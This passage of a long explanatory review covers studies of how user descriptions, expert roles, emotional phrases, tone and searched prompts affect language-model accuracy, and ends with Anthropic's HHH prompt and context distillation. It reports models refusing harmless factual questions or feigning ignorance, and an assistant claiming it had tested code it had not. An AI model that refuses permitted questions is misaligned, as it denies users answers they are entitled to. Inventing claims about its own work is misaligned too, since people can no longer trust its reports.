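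In *Who's Asking?* (2025), Akpinar, Lee and colleagues put a short description of the user before factual questions whose answers don't depend on the asker. Some descriptions suited the question, and others came at random from a large collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask where a German biologist had studied. The table shows accuracy for three of the six models on general trivia (TriviaQA) and biomedical research questions (PubMedQA).

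| Model and test | No description | Suitable user | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, trivia | 87.6% | 85.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trivia | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, trivia | 93.3% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, biomedical | 40.2% | 47.6% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, biomedical | 53.2% | 55.0% | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, biomedical | 45.1% | 47.8% | 41.8% |

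The researchers had instructed every model to be an objective question-answering assistant, which reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The newer models were much steadier on trivia but still lost accuracy on the biomedical questions. None of the six models is current, so the size of the effect today is unknown.

Little of the damage came from imitation. The researchers sorted 2,000 cases in which a random description of the user had changed whether the answer was correct. In 868 of them, the model claimed not to know something, often after answering correctly without the description. In 206, it refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the user. One model wouldn't tell a safecracker which country's parliament is called the Vouli, and lectured him about illegal activities instead. In only 35 cases did a model take on the user's identity, as when one said that as an orthodontist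 it couldn't answer a question about a river.

The user's apparent competence had no consistent effect either. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 37.8% when the user was a senior expert and 33.0% when the user was a beginner. But it did slightly worse for the expert on short factual questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same for both users on the science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on the short factual questions fell from 31.5% to 14.5% for gullible users and to 16.0% for skeptical ones, who included people like a medical historian who insists on primary sources. If the old belief were right, the gullible users would have gotten worse answers, as they did, but the skeptical users would have gotten better ones.

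Other studies do find that models give worse answers to people who seem less educated. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT (2024) put invented user biographies before questions from TruthfulQA and a science test. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the user had little formal education or was not a native speaker of English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions with no biography.

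The old advice to avoid typos has some support. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues at MIT added typos, extra spaces, or hesitant or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing the medical facts. The four models they tested became roughly 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. The models still wrote in their usual polished prose, so they weren't imitating a careless writer.

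## Whether telling a model it is an expert improves its answers

If a base model writes about as well as the author its prompt implies, users can try to get better answers by implying a better author. Reynolds and McDonell described a broader technique, specification by "memetic proxy", in which the user names a character or situation that implies the requirements instead of listing them. Their scene with a teacher and a student works this way because people expect a good teacher to be thorough and correct mistakes. A user could also address a moral question to Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand, since each name implies values and assumptions about the question that would take paragraphs to spell out.

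Telling a model it is an expert indicates what sort of answer the user wants. It adds no facts, so it can make an answer more accurate only if the model could already give a better answer than it would have without being told this.

The expert role in their translation test was a proxy too. The prompt gave a French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". On Babbage, it scored 26.5 BLEU, compared with 23.5 for the bare format. On the larger Curie, it scored 32.9, slightly below the bare format's 33.3. Both beat OpenAI's format, but expertise can't explain most of that lead because the bare format mentions no expert. The role prompt also described the task in a full sentence, which could account for its lead over the bare format on Babbage.

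The idea later became standard advice for chatbots. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) cites a popular Reddit guide from June 2023 that told ChatGPT users to write "Act as a" followed by a role. Advice like this conflates three claims. There is good evidence that a role changes the style of an answer, fairly good evidence that it changes which considerations appear, and poor evidence that it makes the answer more accurate.

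### Style and considerations

Giving a model a role can easily change the style of its answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) asked a model for an email requesting a supervisor's feedback on a financial report. Without a role, it wrote a short, plain message. With a writer's role, it added a subject line, a polite opening and three numbered questions, none of which required extra knowledge. Another model, acting as judge, scored the first email 7 out of 10 and the second 9.

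Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, measured the downsides of such changes. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI chat model, answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. One condition used a general expert role. In another, software picked the most suitable of 38 detailed roles for each question.

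| Rating | No role | General expert | Role picked for the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of six ratings | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The gain in depth and the loss of clarity almost cancelled out, so the average score barely changed even though roles affected the answers. The net effect depended on the question. When users wanted advice, for example about chest pain that got worse on the stairs, picked roles raised the average from 4.38 to 4.40. When they wanted an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, picked roles lowered it from 4.44 to 4.32. The differences are small, and the answers with picked roles were also longer, which can lead a model acting as judge to score them higher.

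Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, took more care to account for answer length. They collected real requests in which users had assigned a role, removed the role from a copy of each, and gave both versions to eight models. With the role, expert depth rose by 18 to 20 percent of the scale for four Qwen models, 11 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and 8 percent for GPT-5.4, but hardly at all for Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. Three people also scored a sample and agreed with the judge model about as well as they agreed with each other.

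In one of their examples, a user wanted Python code to predict and prevent sepsis in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The plain request produced a generic outline. With the words "as a data scientist" added, the answer also dealt with the shortage of sepsis cases in the data and included a warning that giving a lot of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2 out of 5. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it isn't typical, but the change goes well beyond tone. The warning about fluids is a doctor's point rather than a data scientist's, so the role may have led the model to address the whole problem more carefully instead of drawing on the knowledge of one profession.

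In the same study, roles made models much worse at following rules. Ji and colleagues gave the models rules that software could check, such as a word count, a forbidden keyword or a fixed closing phrase. With a role, the share of answers that followed the rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers had gained no depth from the role. Answers with roles also tended to contain slightly more unsupported statistics and names, though this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length.

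### Accuracy on questions with known answers

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, ran the broadest test of accuracy. The current version of the paper covers 162 roles, four families of open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and 2,410 factual questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". No role significantly improved accuracy over giving the model the question alone. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered it.

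Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than roles that didn't. Prompts that told the model who it was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer") did slightly better than prompts that told it who it was ("You are a lawyer"). If the roles had worked by giving the model an expert's competence, telling it that it was the expert should have helped more.

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how well a model would do with the best role for each question. Accuracy rose considerably, but this is an oracle score, like the one Jiang and colleagues calculated for BERT. If each role had an independent 2% chance of correcting a wrong answer, at least one of 162 roles would correct it 96% of the time. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

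Giving a model a role also changes the wording of the prompt, which can change its score by itself. To separate the two effects, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 ways of saying "helpful assistant". Scores varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases on all seven models, so the content of the personas did matter. But its effects often had little to do with expertise. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored highest as an "asexual person", 39 points above its lowest score, which it got as a person with a fascist ideology. GPT-4's scores varied much less, with a gap of under 5 points between its best and worst personas across three tests.

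Expert roles that matched the subject did best in narrow subjects. Averaged over the seven models, a law role ranked first on law questions and using no role ranked second. The psychologist role ranked first on psychology questions, and using no role ranked third. On health questions, however, using no role ranked first, and the eleven medical roles ranked 59th on average. Using no role also ranked first on MMLU as a whole. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the best law role is easy to identify only after the test.

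*Principled Personas*, by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, reported somewhat more favorable results from tests of nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. The researchers counted "no difference" as a success because they were testing whether expert roles do harm. The best result came from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none when it had a fairly specialized role. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters got worse on 22% of tasks with very specialized roles, twice as many as it improved on.

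On average, only specialized roles written for each question produced a significant gain; a simple "expert in math" role did not. Another model wrote the specialized roles after reading the questions, and one of them was an expert in "properties of the ceiling function". A role that specific also indicates which mathematics the question needs, so some of the gain may have come from that hint.

### Gains on one test and losses on another

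A 2026 study by Hu and colleagues gives the clearest example of expert roles improving some answers and worsening others in the same experiment. They tested six models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a judge model scores out of 10, long descriptions of an expert role raised scores in five of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, science and extracting information from text. The largest gain was 0.65 points, for extraction. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding and slightly in mathematics and humanities. On MMLU, accuracy dropped from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a minimal one, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a long description.

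Hu and colleagues concluded that roles help with what models learn in post-training, such as format and tone, and interfere with facts learned earlier. Their "safety monitor" role fits this, since it raised the share of attacks that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. The MT-Bench results are less solid, because each category has only ten questions and the margins of error were often around half a point, nearly as large as the gains. They also varied by model. With matching roles, the average score barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B (7.56 to 7.53), rose for Llama 3.1 (7.23 to 7.46), and fell for Mistral-7B (8.74 to 7.16), which did worse in all eight categories.

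Some of the MMLU losses probably don't reflect lost knowledge either. Llama 3.1 fell from 77.3% to 21.8% on social science, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The researchers had no social scientist among their roles, so they used a long description of a helpful assistant instead of an expert. They scored the test by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the letters A to D, without letting it write anything first. A role that disturbs those probabilities can sharply lower the score even if the model would have answered correctly in a sentence.

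### The best evidence for roles

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, reported some of the largest gains. They told GPT-3.5 that it was an excellent math teacher and that the user was a student, and added a reply in which the model enthusiastically accepted the role. Roles designed for each kind of task beat the plain question on 10 of 12 reasoning tests and tied on the other two. The table shows accuracy with different roles on AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems) and SVAMP (easier word problems).

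| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The police officer and farmer roles produced more than half of the teacher role's gain on AQuA and most of it on SVAMP, so mathematical expertise can explain less than half of the improvement. Kong and colleagues think the roles worked mainly by getting the model to reason in steps. The clearest support comes from a task that required joining the last letters of several words. Without a role, GPT-3.5 answered at once and got 23.8% right. When told it was a teacher, it went through the words one by one and got 84.2% right. Step-by-step reasoning explains less of the gain on AQuA,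 where the model already wrote out steps without a role. The researchers also used AQuA itself to choose between versions of the teacher prompt, and the plainest version scored only 57.1%.

In *Persona is a Double-edged Sword*, Kim, Yang and Jung (2024) found that giving the model a role corrected 40 wrong answers on AQuA's 254 questions but made 35 right ones wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4's average on six tests outside arithmetic rose from 61.4% to 77.1% with a role, but more than three-quarters of that gain came from one task, joining the last letters of words, where its score rose from 19.8% to 92.8%. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did worse with a role on 7 of the 12 tests. The most reliable method was to ask the question both with and without a role and have the model choose between the two answers.

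The largest recent study in favor is *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). It combined a role with an instruction to think step by step, and tested 20 models on seven benchmarks. In about two-thirds of cases, the combination beat both the plain question and the step-by-step instruction alone. This is weak evidence because, for most models, Khan and colleagues tried two roles in three positions and reported only the best result. If all eight prompts were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of the six with roles would beat both prompts without roles 75% of the time.

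Their largest gain, 44 points for Google's Gemma 3 on AQuA, should also be interpreted with caution. Without a role the model scored 21%, about the same as guessing among five options, although it solved 86% of the word problems in GSM8K. The scoring software took the first suitable letter it found in a response, so the role may only have led the model to state its answer in a form the software could read. Conversely, GPT-4o mini dropped from 79% to 20% on AQuA when told it was a poet.

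Roles are therefore most likely to raise accuracy when a model would otherwise answer too quickly or in the wrong form. Asking directly for steps or a particular format may have the same effect. Khan and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which already write out steps. Hu and colleagues tested two small ones, trained on DeepSeek R1's output, and found that an irrelevant role helped with reasoning, coding and science about as much as a matching one.

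### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict between studies arises because they measure different things. Medical roles ranked poorly on the health questions in MMLU, yet Xiao and colleagues found that selected roles raised the average rating of medical answers from 4.39 to 4.46. A cautious, structured reply is useful to someone with chest pain but doesn't improve a multiple-choice score.

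The effect of irrelevant details can also be mistaken for an effect of expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models names and favorite colors, which should have no bearing on a math problem. The worst of these details still made a significant difference in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model, and cut one score by almost 30 points. Each result was the worst of twelve names or six colors, so a typical name or color does less damage. But a study that compares one expert prompt with no prompt can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of adding any sentence at all.

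The models changed as well. For a base model, "the masterful French translator" is evidence about who wrote the next words. In the earlier example with careful and careless writers, typos lowered accuracy to 70.5%, and a role that made it certain that the writer was careful would add almost 25 points. A post-trained model has already learned to answer as a capable assistant. If that training puts the chance of a careful writer at 95%, the same role can add less than 2 points.

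A bad role can still do a lot of harm, as the math rookie did, because performance has much more room to fall than to rise. This account fits the results for post-trained models fairly well. For base models, which the early users were describing, the only direct comparison in this literature is the pair of translation scores from Reynolds and McDonell.

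## Whether special phrases improve answers

Users give a model a role to show what kind of answer they want. They have also tried shorter additions, often called magic words, that are supposed to improve the answer without changing the question. An early one was "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which people write online before a summary of a long post. In 2019, OpenAI added it to the end of news articles to make GPT-2 summarize them.

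OpenAI scored GPT-2's summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. GPT-2 averaged 21.4 with "TL;DR:" and 15.0 without it. But three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, so the phrase got GPT-2 to attempt a summary but not to write a good one.

"TL;DR:" names a task by indicating to a base model what sort of text comes next, as the label "English:" did in the translation test. "Let's think step by step" similarly leads a model to write out a solution. Many phrases that became popular with ChatGPT users only add pressure or change the tone. People told the model that their career depended on the answer, promised it a tip, said please, threatened it or typed in capitals. The implied-author theory gives one reason this might work, since people may reply more carefully when the person asking stresses the stakes.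 But post-training should already steer a model toward careful replies.

The evidence for offering language models tips began with a joke in December 2023, when a Twitter user known as thebes asked GPT-4 for some simple code. Promising it $200 made its answers 11% longer, though not necessarily better. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues tested tips and threats on difficult multiple-choice questions with five models. The offers went up to a trillion dollars, and one of the threats was to kick a puppy. Accuracy on some individual questions changed a lot, but overall scores generally didn't change significantly.

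### The 115% gain

Emotional phrases had much stronger published support. *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds such phrases to prompts. The researchers wrote 11 phrases based on psychological theories, such as "This is very important to my career" and "You'd better be sure", and tested them with six models on 45 tasks. They reported a relative improvement of 115% on 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tests meant to be hard for language models.

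The table shows the average BIG-Bench scores, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert. Some of the task prompts came from people and others from APE, a program that searches for good prompts.

| Source of the task prompts | No phrase | Average of the 11 phrases | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

Li and colleagues don't show how they calculated 115%, but it can be reproduced from the last column. The best phrase raised the score by 17% with the human prompts and by 213% with the APE prompts, which average 115%. The 213% gain started from a score close to what guessing would give. Even with the best phrase, the APE prompts did worse than the human prompts did with no phrase at all.

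In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gain using the average phrase instead of the best one, and got 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. The 2.58% figure appears to cover only the human prompts, because adding up the average scores from those three sets of tests reproduces it (112.61 / 109.78 = 1.0258). With the APE prompts, the average phrase more than doubled the BIG-Bench score, but the increase was less than 3 points out of 100.

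Some of the phrases also contained more than an emotional appeal. The most effective one on BIG-Bench combined a statement that the task was vital to the user's career with a request for a confidence score and a brief explanation of the main reasons for the answer. Asking for reasons changes what the model writes, so any gain from this phrase may have nothing to do with the emotional appeal.

The results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, have a different problem because a model can score as truthful by avoiding the question. Li and colleagues reported that EmotionPrompt improved truthfulness by an average of 19%, again using the best phrase for each model. When they asked an open model called Vicuna whether it was sure of its final answer and suggested another look, its truthfulness rose from 77% to 100%, but the share of its answers that contained any useful information fell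 from 32% to zero.

Emotional phrases may have more effect on open-ended answers, as roles do. In the same study, 106 people rated GPT-4's answers to 30 questions, and the answers to emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average for quality, truthfulness and responsibility. In one of the two cases where the emotional phrase made the answer worse, the added pressure apparently made GPT-4 sound more certain, replacing hedges like "generally" with "completely" and "will not".

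### How choosing the best phrase creates a gain

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and none of 11 phrases has any effect on it. A researcher tests each phrase on a different set of 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The highest of 11 such scores is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the true value, which is 7.3 points here. The best phrase would therefore score about 77% on average, and the researcher could report that it had raised accuracy by 7 points. On 100 new questions, the same phrase would average 70%.

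Larger tests reduce the false gain, which would be about 2.3 points with 1,000 questions per phrase. Using the same questions for every phrase also reduces it, because the phrases' scores can then differ only through questions on which the model's answer changes. But averaging over many tasks doesn't help if the researcher picks a new best phrase for each task, because each winning score is too high.

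Picking the best-scoring phrase out of many can produce a false gain. Bodner tested 53 prompt edits that added no relevant content, and a loose screen, which set no minimum effect size, passed 12 of them as improvements. Measuring the winning phrase on new questions removes the false gain, as does reporting the average of all the phrases.

### Five techniques, tested again

Vaugrante and colleagues also ran new experiments with EmotionPrompt and four other techniques on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. They had found many faulty questions in standard benchmarks, so they hand-picked 750 sound ones, 150 from each of five benchmarks. The questions covered common sense, science, arithmetic and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They chose the EmotionPrompt phrase at random for each question, which avoids the problem of selecting whichever phrase scored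 best.

| Technique | Addition to the prompt | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | "Let's think step by step" | 0% |
| Expert role | A description of an expert | +1% |
| EmotionPrompt | An emotional phrase | +1% |
| User biography | A very educated or very uneducated user | −1% for both |
| Re-reading | The question a second time | Significant gains on the two Llama models only |

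None of the average changes in the first four rows was statistically significant. Re-reading adds no pressure and doesn't change the tone. It may have helped because a language model processes text from left to right, so it can connect the start of a question with the end only when it reaches the second copy. The other four models gained 2% at most.

The study is better at ruling out large general effects than small or specific ones. The six models gave a total of 4,500 answers with each prompt, so the margin of error on the overall averages is under 2 points if we treat the answers as independent. For one model on one benchmark, the margin is about 9 points. The smaller Llama model scored 8.7 points higher on common sense questions with emotional phrases, which could therefore be chance.

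The test of step-by-step prompting is also weaker than it looks, because Vaugrante and colleagues let the models write freely before a marked final answer, and many of them reasoned without being told to. GPT-4o wrote an average of 531 characters with the plain prompt and 931 with the step-by-step phrase, with almost no difference in accuracy. This shows that the phrase adds little for a model that already writes out steps, but not whether the steps themselves help, since the plain prompt didn't prevent them. The researchers note that GPT-3.5 often answered without steps and the phrase still didn't improve its accuracy significantly, so unprompted reasoning may not explain the whole result.

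### Politeness, threats and capital letters

Studies of politeness have produced contradictory headline results. In *Mind Your Tone* (2025), Om Dobariya and Akhil Kumar of Pennsylvania State University put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones. The model got 80.8% right when the prompts were very polite and 84.8% when they were very rude, with openings like "Hey gofer, figure this out." The difference is equivalent to two questions. In a second paper, also called *Mind Your Tone* (2026), they repeated the test and got 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones.

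*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found a slight tendency in the opposite direction. The study compared polite, neutral and rude prompts on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, using 1,446 questions in six subjects. Of the 54 comparisons within single subjects, four were statistically significant, and the largest difference was 3.2 points, in philosophy. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three significant results, and the researchers didn't correct for this. Rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that included them, so they may have a small disadvantage.

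Dobariya and Kumar then found some much larger effects. They tested four models on 570 questions from the MMLU exam and added flattery and threats to the list of tones. The models had to reply with a single letter and no explanation. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's accuracy by 11 points, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10 points.

Two months later, in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) gave the same models MMLU questions again but told them to reason step by step. The table compares neutral and threatening prompts in the two experiments.

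| Model | Letter only, neutral | Letter only, threat | With steps, neutral | With steps, threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

When the models wrote out steps, no tone changed any model's accuracy by more than 3 points, and the effect of a threat reversed in three of the four models. A user couldn't have predicted these results from the first experiment. The researchers had also reworded the threats and the other openings, so the steps may not be the only reason the results differed.

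Tone had a larger effect on length. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote an average of 1,222 tokens after a neutral opening and 2,195 after a polite one, which matters to customers who pay by the token. But some openings also contained instructions. The rude one included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and it produced the shortest answers from three of the four models. A polite request to be brief might have had the same effect.

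Emotional phrases have done no better in newer tests. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, opened questions with a sentence expressing the user's happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. Across six benchmarks, most changes in accuracy were small and followed no consistent pattern, though they varied more on questions about social situations. On GSM8K, the school word problems, the largest change from an opening sentence was a drop of 1.8 points. Paraphrasing the problem lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points, perhaps because rewording can lose or blur a detail needed for the solution. Stronger emotions made little difference on medical questions, where "I am extremely angry" had about the same effect as "I am angry".

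Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question. Its choices did at least as well as the average emotional sentence on all five benchmarks they tried, so there may be a weak signal to exploit. But they didn't have the network choose among unemotional sentences, which might have worked just as well.

A smaller study suggests that tone may affect a model's opinions more than its accuracy. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, found that adding emotional phrases to prompts changed GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 2.2% at most. Encouraging phrases written by GPT-4o mini made its feedback on math solutions more positive in 73% of comparisons. But encouraging phrases written by people did so in only 48%, and GPT-4o mini also judged which feedback was more positive, so this is weak evidence.

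The most careful recent test used decision models, which classify a text by assigning a probability to each possible label. In November 2026, Bodner tried five polite openings on 600 new items from each of four datasets. They lowered the accuracy of his main model, Jev, by an average of 0.1 points, while a line in capitals telling it to think carefully raised accuracy by 0.25 points. He had decided in advance that a change of less than 2 points was too small to act on, and both results met that standard. Polite openings also met it on four of seven other models, though they lowered the accuracy of one OpenAI model by 1.4 points. Compared with a neutral opening of the same length, polite openings and assigned roles may have raised Jev's accuracy by about one point, but this could easily be chance.

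### When wording and format matter

Changing the content of a prompt had far larger effects on the same model. Adding a one-line description of each option raised Jev's accuracy by 25 points when the options had invented names. Bodner also cites a study in which rewording the rule for ranking support tickets changed the model's accuracy by 24 points. Unlike "please", a description or a rule gives the model information it needs.

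Older experiments show that models do not always respond to the meaning of a prompt. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick (2021) trained language models on a small number of examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts asked the right question, while others were irrelevant or misleading, such as one that asked whether the text was sports news. The models often learned just as fast with the irrelevant or misleading ones. The choice of answer words mattered much more, and models did badly if they had to write "no" for yes and "yes" for no. The training examples showed the models what to do, so they had little need for the instruction. A post-trained model given no examples relies on it much more.

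Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of few-shot prompts, for example by writing "PASSAGE" instead of "Passage:" or altering the spaces between parts. On one task, this changed a Llama 2 model's accuracy by 76 points, though the median difference between the best and worst formats was about 7.5 points. Some of that median difference comes from comparing the best and worst of several noisy scores, which would differ even if format had no effect, but chance can't produce a gap of 76 points.

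Scoring methods can explain part of such a gap. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Andong Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Many evaluations compare the probabilities of the answer letters or look for an exact string of text. These methods can miss correct answers, and probably did in some tests of roles. When Hua and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was right, scores varied much less between templates, and the ranking of the models became more stable. They concluded that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues had found similar faults when they checked scoring methods from other studies by hand.

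A strict scorer is still a fair test for some uses. If a company's software can read only a single letter, a correct answer in a full sentence is a failure. But counting that answer as wrong would be misleading in a test of what the model knows.

### Software that searches for prompts

If nobody can predict which wording will work, a program can try many and keep the best. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues (2022) did this with Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). The program gives a language model examples of a task, and the model proposes instructions that might have produced them. The program then scores each instruction on more examples and keeps the best, and the model can write variations on those. On 24 simple tasks, APE's instructions did as well as or better than human ones. APE also found a longer version of the step-by-step phrase, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", which raised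 text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K by another 2.3 points, to 43.0%.

Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) gave the model more feedback. In their method, OPRO, a language model receives earlier instructions with their scores and writes new ones that might score higher. One of its best instructions for GSM8K, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step," became famous. The table shows the scores of PaLM 2-L, a base model, when its answers began with different sentences.

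| Opening sentence | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | 80.2% |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8% |
| "Let's solve the problem together." | 60.5% |
| "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." | 49.4% |

The program searched using a small sample of training questions, and these scores come from separate test questions, so picking a lucky winner can't explain the lead of more than 8 points. The last sentence combines the ideas of the two above it and does much worse than either. If the winner works because a deep breath calms the model, that result would also need explaining.

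A prompt that works well on one model may not work on another. Zhou and colleagues reported that APE matched or beat human prompts on 17 of 21 BIG-Bench tasks, using OpenAI's 2022 models. When Li and colleagues used APE prompts on 21 BIG-Bench tasks with six other models, the average score was 2.39, less than a quarter of the score for human prompts. That low average made the 115% gain possible.

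## How character prompts shaped the training and theory of AI assistants

Early users could get GPT-3 to play an AI assistant for a session. Cammarata's "yo be real" prompt described a brilliant AI, and one AI Dungeon player recalls writing a scenario in the summer of 2020 about talking with a friendly, helpful AI. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, a new company founded by former OpenAI staff, wrote a much longer prompt of this kind and measured its effects. They then trained models to behave much the same way without the prompt.

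### Fourteen sample conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless (HHH), terms they defined in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and doesn't overstate its confidence or abilities. A harmless one avoids giving offense and refuses to help with dangerous acts. These aims conflict when a user wants help with something harmful.

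Their prompt contained fourteen invented conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before they had any tests to tune it on. At 4,600 words, it was far too long for GPT-3's context window, but Anthropic's models had a window four times as large. The researchers presented the prompt as few-shot learning and cited OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, which several of them had helped write. Its similarity to the players' scenarios may be a coincidence.

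They tried the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. To test the three aims, they wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response, and checked which response the model favored. The prompt generally helped larger models more.

| Test | Smaller models | 13 and 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Favoring the better response | Smaller gain | Larger gain |
| Toxic language after a toxic opening | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
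| Writing Python functions | Worse | Better |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |

The models improved on the harmlessness questions even though the assistant never refused anything in the fourteen conversations. This fits the implied-author theory, since a polite and accurate assistant would probably also refuse to help build a bomb.

A single sample conversation provided most of the full prompt's benefit. Crowd workers who didn't know which prompt had produced each response preferred the full prompt to a one-conversation version 56% of the time with the 13-billion-parameter model and 53% with the largest. As in the French translation test, the prompt apparently helped the model identify the task more than learn it. But the workers also preferred the largest model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time, so they may have missed real differences.

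Two of the gains in the table may have another explanation. In the toxicity test, the researchers gave the unprompted model only the start of a sentence, but in the prompted version the user also asked for a non-toxic ending. In the Python test, the prompted assistant began its answer by claiming that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. That claim works like Sabeti's "award winning", and might have improved the code even without the fourteen conversations.

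Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompting to be enough. Their models still made up facts in conversation, and they worried that a model would imitate an honest-seeming expert instead of being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight.

### Training a prompt into a model

The prompt filled most of the context window and left only about 1,500 tokens for anything else. To get rid of it, Askell and colleagues invented context distillation, which works in three steps:

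1. They put the prompt in front of other text. Half of this was ordinary training text, and half was questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange, with the answers labeled as the assistant's.
2. They ran the 52-billion-parameter model on the combined text. At each position they recorded its 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities, and lumped all other tokens together.
3. They removed the prompt and trained models of every size to give the same probabilities from the remaining text alone.

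The training minimizes this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Here C is the prompt, X is the text that follows it, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first. For a single token, it is the sum of p₀(x | C) × ln[p₀(x | C) / p_θ(x)] over all possible tokens x.

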